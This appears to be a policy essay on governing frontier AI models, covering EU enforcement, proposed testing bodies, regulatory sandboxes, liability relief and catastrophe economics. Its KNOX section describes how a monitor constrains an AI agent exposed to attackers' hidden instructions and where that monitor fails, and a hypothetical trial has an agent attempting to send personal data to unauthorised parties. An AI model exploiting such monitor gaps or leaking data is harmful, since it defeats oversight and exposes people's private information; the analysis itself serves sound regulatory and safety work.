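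If the Commission finds a probable breach of the Act, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also see the documents the findings are based on, with confidential material removed. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Certain steps, including a request for access to the model, restart that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases.

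The Commission does not have to wait for this process in an emergency. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, against an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. AISI and CAISI lack this power, and the regulation sets clearer limits on it than the US government had in June.

One limit is that the Commission needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, not just that the model is dangerous. This may make little difference in practice, because a provider that released a very dangerous model without adequate safeguards would probably breach its duty to mitigate systemic risk.

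The regulation also doesn't require a test before each release, so the Commission might not evaluate a model until millions of people are using it. It began cautiously, with requests for information in late August. The EU route is therefore best understood as a power to inspect, backed by fines, rather than an approval process that every frontier model must pass.

### An industry referee or a federal agency

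Two leading developers proposed more permanent arrangements for the United States in the summer of 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to a testing body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, deception and risks from autonomous agents. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Once its methods had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass its tests before deployment in the US market, TechCentral reports. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style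 referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

Industry funding would help pay for expert staff and large-scale tests, which cost far more than the US centre can afford. Thirty days would also fit the pace of frontier releases much better than the nine or ten months an FCA trial takes from application to finish. But the developers would be paying their own examiner. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. His company competes with them, but his worry is legitimate because the largest firms could write standards that only they can afford to meet.

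Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Such an agency could block a model even if the developer objected, and it would not need the industry to approve its standards. Its weakness would be political, because a government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. The law would therefore have to define the grounds for blocking a model, the evidence required and a right of appeal. Anthropic asked for roughly this kind of process in its statement on Fable 5.

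Neither plan would necessarily have prevented the suspension in June. Government experts had already tested Fable 5, and 30 more days of similar tests might have missed Amazon's technique too. An agreed procedure for handling flaws found after release would have helped more. But as TechCentral points out, Hassabis's body would leave the government's export control powers intact. Amodei's agency would too, unless the law creating it restricted those powers.

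Hassabis's plan has since moved ahead without the government oversight that was meant to make it independent. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google. Less than two weeks later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had originally wanted federal oversight. FINRA can discipline brokers because it operates under public authority. Without that authority, a body set up by the developers could publish a bad result but could not stop a company that rejected the result from releasing its model.

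Amodei's agency remains a proposal. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, and one of his former advisers ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections could revive efforts to pass safety rules, though a clash with the president seems likely. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules.

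### Substitutes or different jobs?

The table compares a typical sandbox with the two kinds of government testing that now exist.

| | Regulatory sandbox | Voluntary testing by AISI or CAISSI | EU evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A product in a particular use, and how the law applies to it | A model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards | A general-purpose model, its risks and its provider's compliance |
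| Who chooses to take part | The firm applies and the regulator selects | The developer agrees to give access | The Commission decides and the provider must cooperate |
| Legal relief | Guidance, sometimes protection from fines, rarely a waiver | None | None |
| Exposure of the public | Often a limited number of real users | No users, but a risk to outsiders if containment fails | No users needed, with the same risk from poor containment |
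| Output | An exit report, and sometimes guidance for other firms | Findings for the developer, some of them public | Evidence that can support orders or fines |
| Power to stop a release | Can stop the trial, and can refuse a licence if the product needs one | None | Can keep a model off the market if there is evidence of a breach |

Sandboxes and government tests provide different evidence. Attacking the underlying model could not have shown AISI whether TORTUS's safeguards worked in a clinic, and TORTUS's trial could not show whether the model would complete a 32-step attack on a network.

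In a sandbox, regulatory relief is also tied to public exposure. A firm may need permission to try its product on real customers, and the regulator accepts a small risk to those customers in order to learn how the product works in practice. Government testing before release usually involves no customers, so the developer needs no exemption from the rules that protect them. Offering relief in return for such a test would mostly reward cooperation. That might be justified if developers refused to cooperate otherwise, but several already cooperate without it.

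Government testing and sandboxes overlap in some ways. Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI had features that people value in sandboxes, such as early access, frequent contact and a chance to fix problems in private. A sandbox could also bring in AISI's experts to attack a chatbot's safeguards. Government testing is already the better choice for a frontier developer that wants outside scrutiny of its model, because the testers know more about the model's risks and the developer avoids a long application. It can replace a sandbox for that purpose, which gives frontier developers one more reason not to apply to one.

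Government testing before release is a poor substitute for a sandbox for companies that build products on someone else's model. If AISI finds that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, a start-up that uses the model to rank job applicants still doesn't know whether its tool discriminates against older people, or what European law requires it to tell applicants. Likewise, if a sandbox finds that the tool treats applicants fairly, the model may still be dangerous when used for another purpose. A regulator that accepted either result in place of the other would leave a serious risk unexamined.

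When a product relies on a new frontier model, a sandbox regulator should want the government test results before it admits real users to a trial, because it cannot run those tests itself. The regulator would have reason to delay the trial if the model had failed seriously. If the results were good, it could concentrate on the product, but it would have to check that the product uses the version that was tested.

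## What would a sandbox designed for frontier models look like?

A sandbox designed for frontier models would start before release, test a specific version in stages, and produce evidence that a regulator could check without holding the model. Each of the main proposals covers part of this. OpenAI has suggested legal relief for companies that cooperate with government testers, the British government wants to suspend rules that hold back AI products, and a group of computer scientists has built a prototype for supervising AI agents. Other parts come from work on staged approval and private certification.

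### OpenAI's offer of access in return for relief

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies in its suggestions to the White House for the US AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The government would get access to companies' models and information about them, and the companies would get relief from state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year.

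The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a reworked US AI Safety Institute. Companies of any size could test their models at federal agencies' secure facilities. They would also get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, and easier access to government contracts. A separate sandbox for American start-ups would give participants liability protection, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state law in this way.

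The start-up sandbox is an odd fit for the rules it would waive. OpenAI's example of such rules was SB 1047, the vetoed California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Few start-ups could afford to train a model that large, so the exemption would have been worth much more to a company like OpenAI. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane described a broader deal in which companies that voluntarily worked with the institute to review their models could get this protection.

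The submission doesn't specify how long a trial would last, what would count as failing, or whether a developer that failed would keep its exemption. Without such terms, a developer could earn relief by taking part, whatever the tests found.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the UK's technology department, DSIT, proposed a sandbox in its call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab*. The Lab would grant AI products time-limited exemptions from existing rules that obstruct them. It would accept start-ups, large British companies, public bodies and "global AI developers", so a frontier developer could apply.

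For example, British regulations require a registered health professional to take legal responsibility for interpreting each X-ray or CT scan, so an AI tool can draft a report but cannot issue one alone. The Lab could suspend that requirement for a supervised pilot. Each participant's licence would set safeguards, monitoring and restrictions, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. If the pilot went well, ministers could change the rule permanently through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a full act.

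DSIT offered two options for supervising sandboxes. In one, a central Lab would work with the sector regulators and draw on AISI's knowledge of advanced AI. In the other, a lead regulator would run each sandbox. The central option suits general-purpose technology better. One of DSIT's examples of a possible sandbox was agentic AI in professional services.

The Lab could never modify certain "red line" rules. The department intended these to include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property, and people harmed in a pilot could still sue. But the scan rule is itself meant to protect patients, so somebody would have to decide which safety rules were red lines. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among them, and why the government was reluctant to introduce safety duties in an AI bill. The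 minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Lab would have safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026).

Earl Russell's second question points to a limit on how useful the Lab can be for frontier models. An exemption is valuable only if a rule prevents a developer from doing something, and Britain doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model. The Lab could help a developer sell an AI radiologist, but it has little to offer in return for testing the underlying model.

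The version with power to change rules still needs legislation. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the government intended to introduce it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026), and the King's Speech in May announced a Regulating for Growth Bill with sandboxes for the whole economy (Pinsent Masons, *King’s Speech*). In July, government guidance still said that the government would seek the powers (*Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect*, 2026). The UK has since changed prime minister. In September the new chancellor promised powers to help businesses test technologies such as delivery robots (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). But a competition bill from the same King's Speech appears to have been shelved (Travers Smith, *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham*, 2026), so the May announcement doesn't guarantee that the sandbox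 powers will become law.

Meanwhile, the government has launched an advisory AI Growth Lab, starting with legal services. It brings together four regulators, including those for solicitors and data protection. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that legal requirements stay the same and that taking part does not amount to approval.

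### KNOX: a record the regulator can check

A regulator supervising an AI agent needs to know what the agent did, but the developer may refuse to hand over its model. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, present a technical answer. KNOX runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of what software it is running. The prototype used Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips, and handled each request in five steps:

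1. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects the job to need, in order. A tool call is an instruction to another program, such as "fetch these reviews" or "send this email".
2. KNOX turns the list into a policy manifest. This adds the privacy laws that apply, the operating system functions the job needs, and conditions for stopping, such as a time limit.
3. A second model, the executor, does the work. It sees emails and web pages that may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, so it cannot act directly. It proposes each tool call to a monitor.
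4. The monitor allows the call only if the tool, its settings and its place in the sequence match the manifest. A third model judges whether any disclosure of personal data is lawful. A hospital's agent might be allowed to send lab results to an insurer for payment, for example, but not to a marketing company.
5. KNOX records every action and every decision to allow or block it, and the processor signs a summary of the record.

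The record is hard to falsify because each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before. KNOX computes the fingerprint for entry *i* as *cᵢ* = H(*cᵢ₋₁* ‖ *seqᵢ* ‖ *mᵢ*), where H is a hash function that turns any data into a short code, *cᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, *seqᵢ* is the entry's number, *mᵢ* is a hash of its content, and ‖ means joining the items together. If someone deletes, reorders or edits an entry, the final fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. Regulators in several countries can repeat this check without seeing the model's weights, and a hash of the weights confirms which version ran. That would help prove that the released version is the tested one, which is a basic difficulty in testing frontier models.

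Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 scenarios involving 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack, with three small executor models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. KNOX blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that matched it. This result is unsurprising because the monitor simply checks whether two codes are equal. The monitor could not detect everything a compromised tool did internally. In a set of 100 cases, it stopped only 74% of forbidden system operations on its own, and limits in the operating system stopped the rest.

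The privacy judgments were less reliable. With two of the executors, KNOX blocked all unlawful disclosures, but with Google's Gemma model it blocked only 81.8%. It also wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures, depending on the executor. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to running time, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware.

All the tools were simulated and returned placeholder answers, so the results show the mechanism works but not that it could supervise a frontier agent in a real company. KNOX also assumes that the user's request is honest and that attackers can reach the agent only through outside material such as web pages. If the user asks for malicious software, or the planner chooses a harmful method, the manifest will permit the harmful steps and the processor will sign an accurate record of them.

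An exact plan may be a suitable requirement for an email assistant, but GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, and no planner could list every step of such work in advance. The monitor would block most useful changes of plan. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness because they regard the share of blocked actions as evidence the regulator can use.

Everyone must also trust Intel and Nvidia. The design does not cover attacks by people with physical access to the machine or eliminate leaks through timing and similar clues. The signed statement does not directly confirm that KNOX installed the operating system limits, a check that Duddu and colleagues leave to future work.

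KNOX is a technical sandbox that a regulator could use within a regulatory sandbox, although the paper calls it the first regulatory sandbox. Participation in regulatory sandboxes is voluntary under the AI Act, but the paper's abstract says that companies must use one before deployment.

### Staged approval and private certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) shows what a regulator might ask for before each stage of development. It models its scheme on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft types. A developer planning to train a model above a high computing threshold would first need a Training Authorization. To get one, it would have to describe the model, provide a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and let the regulator verify its security.

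During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would get a deployment card stating where and how the developer could release it and the developer's continuing safety duties.

The scheme's advantage is that the regulator gets involved before a dangerous model exists. *Certified Safe* warned in 2024 that developers might use unapproved models internally, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model involved in the July 2026 breach. Other difficulties the paper identified have grown since, especially designing reliable experiments. Nobody has a list of requirements for a general-purpose model like the one aircraft regulators have for a wing, and many existing tests are now too easy for the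 best models.

Dean Ball, who argues with Ramakrishnan for regulating developers rather than models, opposes giving this power to a single licensing body. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to publish safety standards and audit the developers that choose to join. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

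If a single body chooses the wrong test, the whole industry uses it, whereas several bodies can try different methods. Private bodies can also pay salaries the EU's AI Office cannot. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would let the government withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, though officials would need enough expertise to recognise lenient work.

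| | OpenAI's 2025 proposal | AI Growth Lab | KNOX | Staged approval | Private certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | US AI companies, with a separate sandbox for start-ups | Firms of any size and public bodies | Any developer with suitable hardware | Every developer above a computing threshold, by law | Developers that opt in |
| What is tested | Models, mainly for national security risks | Products that current rules obstruct | An agent's actions | A model, from before training | A developer's safety practices |
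| What the developer gives | Access and information | Trial data and compliance with a licence | A signed record | Capability estimates and test results | Access for auditors |
| What it receives | Threat intelligence, and for some, liability protection and relief from state rules | A temporary exemption | Secrecy for its model | Permission to train, then to release | Protection from some lawsuits |
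| Who supervises | Commerce Department | A central Lab or lead regulator | Any regulator that trusts the hardware | One public regulator | Private bodies licensed by government |
| How it ends | Not specified | Time limit, early closure or a permanent rule change | Not specified | Release with continuing duties | Expiry or withdrawal of the certificate |

### A hypothetical model from entry to exit

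Suppose a national sandbox combines the useful parts of these proposals, and a developer is about to train Heron, a model meant to do long office and programming tasks. The sandbox is voluntary and has a central office like the Growth Lab's, with access to government specialists.

Heron enters the sandbox before its main training run. The developer estimates what the model will be able to do at several points in training and submits a safety case for containment, which an independent reviewer checks. The two sides then agree on a sandbox plan modelled on *Certified Safe*, with red lines and an experiment for each requirement. If the developer claims that Heron asks before making a payment, the plan specifies how testers will try to make it pay without asking, and what failure rate is acceptable. The developer's ordinary legal duties continue, and anyone harmed can still claim compensation.

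The developer expects Heron to complete a simulated network attack in 20% of attempts halfway through training, but it succeeds in 50%. The plan requires a pause because the reviewer approved the barriers for a weaker model. Training resumes after the developer strengthens the barriers.

After training, Heron stays on secure government premises without internet access for 30 days, about as long as Hassabis suggested for pre-release testing. Government specialists and a licensed private evaluator attack it with its safeguards on and off. They can use classified information about real threats, as OpenAI proposed, and share what the developer needs to fix the weaknesses they find.

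For the next 60 days, 20 companies use Heron with all its safeguards on, for real but reversible tasks. A system like KNOX records its actions, with manifests that allow some changes of plan. The monitor blocks 600 of the 200,000 actions Heron attempts, or 0.3%, which is below the plan's limit of 0.5%. But staff read the blocked cases and find that 540 were harmless changes of plan and 60 were attempts to send personal data to someone with no right to it. If the monitor caught only 81.8% of such attempts, as with Gemma, about 13 more got through. The plan should therefore set limits by type of failure, because Heron would have passed under a single overall limit.

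The developer repairs the fault, and the companies repeat the affected tasks. The exit report identifies the tested version by its hash and lists the failures, the repairs and the uses nobody tested. Regulators for finance, medicine and other fields receive a copy, so they don't have to repeat the work when a bank or hospital wants to use Heron. The trial closes 90 days after release, once the office has compared the first reports from the public with the trial's results. A later version would need new tests for whatever the developer had changed.

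This design would take about three months, between the end of training and release. That is much quicker than a typical FCA trial but slow by the industry's standards.

### The line between a sandbox and licensing

Heron's trial is a sandbox only as long as the developer can leave. If the developer had refused to pause training, it would have lost its place in the trial, the government's help and any legal relief, but it could have carried on under the ordinary law. If the law required the office's permission to continue, the same tests and plan would be part of a licensing system. The scheme in *Certified Safe* is a licensing system from its first stage.

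A sandbox can operate within a licensing system, as the FCA's does. But most frontier models need no licence, so a government that made approval compulsory would be creating a new requirement.

A scheme can also become compulsory in practice. If participants were exempt from expensive state rules, their competitors might not be able to afford to stay out. A developer might also join for fear of an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. In either case, the office would effectively decide who could compete, without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law should provide.

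A voluntary trial works well when the likely problem is a weak safeguard, which the developer usually wants to repair anyway. It is least dependable when the tests find a danger that the developer cannot fix quickly, because the developer is then most tempted to leave the trial. A government that wants to be able to stop such a model needs a law that allows it to, whether or not it also runs a sandbox.

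### Lost protection and unproven benefits

Critics object that sandboxes for generative AI would weaken legal protection in return for unproven benefits. The case for the Growth Lab gives them some support. DSIT expects participating companies to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox, whereas Cornelli and colleagues found a gain of about 15% for the FCA's participants. The department also cites the FCA's 40% faster route to market as evidence for sandboxes that modify legislation. But the FCA's early start-ups mostly used restricted licences, so the figure is weak evidence of what exemptions would add.

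Exemptions may also address the wrong problem. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the Lab but argues that the biggest barriers to adopting AI are skills gaps, data that is not ready to use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. Suspending a rule would not remove these barriers.

The risk grows when a pilot leads to a permanent change. By the rule of three, an AI tool that read 10,000 scans without a serious mistake might still make up to 300 serious mistakes per million scans. A minister who changed the rule for every hospital on that evidence would be relying on far too small a test.

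Supporters can reply that a sandbox need not remove any rule. The advisory Growth Lab and Heron's trial both leave every legal requirement in place. For a frontier model with few specific duties, such a trial would add supervision where there had been little, and the objection about lost protection would not apply.

This answers the objection but makes it harder to attract participants. Without exemptions, the office could offer a frontier developer threat intelligence, expert testing and an exit report that other regulators accept. Those might be enough for a developer that wants hospitals and banks as customers. A developer that sells mainly to the public could get much of the same testing from AISI or its American counterpart without the 60-day trial, so it would probably ask for legal relief before agreeing to the trial.

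## Should legal relief extend to systemic and catastrophic risks?

A frontier developer that asks for legal relief in return for a trial could want protection from fines (enforcement relief), the suspension of a rule (a waiver), or protection from lawsuits (liability relief). Suppose an AI agent in a sandbox trial deletes a hospital's patient records. With enforcement relief, the regulator would not fine the developer, but the hospital could still claim compensation. A waiver might have allowed the agent to work without a person's approval, which could make it harder for the hospital to prove that the developer was at fault. Liability relief would remove some or all of the hospital's claim, and the hospital would bear that part of the loss.

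Legal relief is easiest to justify as a narrow promise not to fine developers for breaches they report promptly. Waiving safety rules or victims' claims is much harder to justify for catastrophic risks, because even without a waiver a developer would pay for only a fraction of the harm.

### Fines and damages under the AI Act

Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act protects sandbox participants from fines, but they remain liable under EU and national law for any damage their trials cause to third parties. The article does not add to the ordinary liability rules, so a victim may still have to prove fault, depending on the country.

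The authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply. The authority can still order a participant to correct problems, and can end a trial if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk.

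This split is sensible. An authority that approved the plan and advised the participant shares some responsibility for a breach, so it can reasonably promise not to punish one. The hospital in the example did not approve the plan, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

It is less clear whether the protection could cover fines on model developers. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

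If a company tests a hiring tool in a national sandbox and the trial reveals a breach by the developer of the underlying model, Article 57(12) protects the company but not the developer, which did not take part in the sandbox.

A developer that tested its own chatbot in a sandbox run by the AI Office would have a better argument for protection from fines. Article 57(12) rules out fines for "infringements of this Regulation", which on its face includes the duties for models. Article 57(3a) also gives the AI Office the national authority's role in such a sandbox. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same institution would give the guidance and impose the fines.

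However, the sandbox plan would cover a system rather than the model behind it. A plan for testing a chatbot's filters is unlikely to include guidance on how the developer protects its model from theft. The sentence on fines also mentions only "prospective providers", which fits a chatbot before release better than a model already on sale. On a fair reading, the protection from Article 101 fines would therefore cover only conduct that was in the plan and that the AI Office had advised on. It would not cover the developer's sales of the same model to other companies. The AI Office has yet to open a sandbox, so the question is still theoretical.

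### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate on 10 September 2025, would go further than the AI Act by suspending rules. It would let companies test and launch AI without "outdated or inflexible federal rules", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the scheme.

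Almost any company could apply, provided it is subject to US jurisdiction and has a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or plans to set one up within 180 days of signing its agreement. The bill sets no limit on size, and a product qualifies if any part of it uses AI. Both a frontier developer and a bank that uses AI for one step of a loan decision could enter.

Under the bill, participants could ask for waivers of federal agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to adopt. They could not get waivers of statutes or state law, so the bill would not provide the relief from state rules that OpenAI requested in 2025.

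OSTP would have 14 days to send an application to every agency whose rules it affected. Each agency would then have 90 days, extendable once by 30 days, to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If an agency missed the deadline, the OSTP director would presume that it did not object. If it refused, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm and how likely that was. The company could then appeal to the director, who could override the refusal and approve the waiver if the company had dealt with the agency's concerns.

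The director could also propose waivers that no company had requested, and any company could apply to use them once they were granted. If an agency refused such a proposal, the director would reply to the agency's objections and, it appears, also judge whether that reply was good enough.

A waiver would last two years, and a participant could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. The FCA suggests that tests in its sandbox last three to six months. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the participant was breaking its agreement. Every year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could approve the changes through a faster procedure than usual.

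People harmed by a participant would keep most of their rights. No waiver could remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or seek a court order. A company whose network a test agent broke into might not count as a consumer. But the bill leaves all law outside the waiver unchanged, so the company could still sue for negligence under state law. The waiver might weaken the company's case, because victims sometimes prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule.

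The U.S. Senate bill's definitions of risk fit harms from ordinary products better than catastrophes. Agencies must consider health and safety risks, which the bill defines as risks "likely to cause" death, bodily harm or a substantial adverse effect on health. A one-in-10,000 chance of mass death is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word, so an agency might struggle to refuse a waiver because of it. The bill defines economic damage as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which seems to leave out a cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for a week. The list of risks does not include national security.

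The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then face Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

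### Deregulation or experiment?

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the bill as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's text partly supports this description. A company could ask for a waiver of almost any agency rule, the White House could start the process itself, and an agency's failure to respond would count in favour of the waiver. However, each participant would have to sign an agreement on reducing the risks and report harmful incidents within 72 hours, which ordinary deregulation would not require.

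The libertarian Cato Institute supports the idea of a federal sandbox but has serious doubts about this one. It argues that agencies can learn from waivers which rules are out of date, and cites a 2020 World Bank survey in which half of the agencies with sandboxes reported revising their rules as a result. That is encouraging, but the agencies were reporting on their own schemes, and the revisions may not have improved the rules.

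Its other argument, which bears more directly on catastrophes, is that a government may need to relax rules quickly in an emergency, as American regulators did when they authorised COVID-19 vaccines, and that a permanent sandbox would let it do so for AI. This is a good reason to have emergency waivers, but a weaker one for granting a company ten years of relief in normal times.

The Cato Institute worries that a president could use waivers of up to a decade to favour particular companies or get around Congress, and that participation could become an economic necessity. It also notes that the bill gives OSTP and the agencies no money for the work. Cato would limit the scope and length of waivers and add a way to veto the decisions. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, joined a letter opposing the bill that also highlighted the length of the waivers.

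The Cato Institute also concedes that regulation has not significantly hindered consumer AI. It says the main obstacles are in health care, transport and finance, where developers might need waivers for particular products. This gives little support to waiving rules on the catastrophic risks of the underlying models.

### Relief in return for verified safety

Legislators could instead limit relief to developers that pass an independent check. California considered a generous version of this approach in SB 813 and enacted a much weaker one.

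The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and products. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. Dean Ball's plan for private certification would also protect developers from lawsuits, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the bill would extend this protection to companies that only used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company puts certified driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and keeps using it until a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

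SB 813's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the bill's immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took due care, but the victim could have rebutted this with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version the same way.

The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show the audit to a court, which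 may still find the developer careless.

This bargain preserves victims' claims, but it gives developers little legal reason to pay for an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough of an incentive. That is plausible for a company selling to hospitals, but less so for one whose customers never ask about audits.

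Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, to limit frontier model developers' liability specifically for catastrophes, or "critical harms", which include deaths and serious injuries. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and not if it had been negligent. OpenAI supported the bill, as Tolomia reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026).

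Requiring developers to publish reports is also much weaker than requiring verification, since nobody independent would have to check the reports. PPC Land reports that a developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. Minor versions can differ a good deal, as Anthropic found when it compared Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1.

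The bill met strong opposition. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project cites a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His organisation commissioned or ran the poll and opposes the bill, so the exact figure should be read with some caution. In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

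That spring the Illinois legislature passed another frontier bill, SB 315, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The companies' support suggests that some frontier developers will accept mandatory audits without protection from lawsuits.

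A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally offered developers of frontier models a different trade. They would have to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In return, states could not impose new obligations on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. That list does not include victims' negligence claims. In November, one of the sponsors released a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That change would remove much of the bill's benefit to developers.

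### A hypothetical catastrophe

Liability is meant to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but it works badly for catastrophes, even when the law gives companies no relief from it.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can pay no more than that before going bankrupt, so its own expected cost is only $5 million. The other 95% of the expected loss falls on victims and taxpayers. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

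Suppose a safety measure costing $20 million would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so society should want the developer to adopt it. But it would save the developer only $2.5 million in expected damages, so a developer that thought only about lawsuits would not buy it.

The table adds two smaller harms and shows the effect of capping the same developer's liability at $5 billion.

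| Possible harm | Chance | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost with full liability | Developer's expected cost with a $5 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The cap weakens the developer's incentive to be careful most in the middle row, where it removes $45 million of expected cost. In the bottom row it removes only $4.5 million, because liability provided little incentive to begin with. A legal definition of catastrophic harm would probably also cover disasters that the developer could have paid for, and in those cases relief would remove a strong reason to be careful. A government that looked only at the worst case might miss this and conclude that relief was nearly harmless.

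Managers may be more careful than these figures imply, because they do not want to lose their company or live through a disaster. But victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them. They might also recover much less than $50 billion, because a developer's market value depends largely on its expected profits, which a catastrophe would probably destroy. Nobody could measure a one-in-10,000 risk precisely enough to use it in a real calculation.

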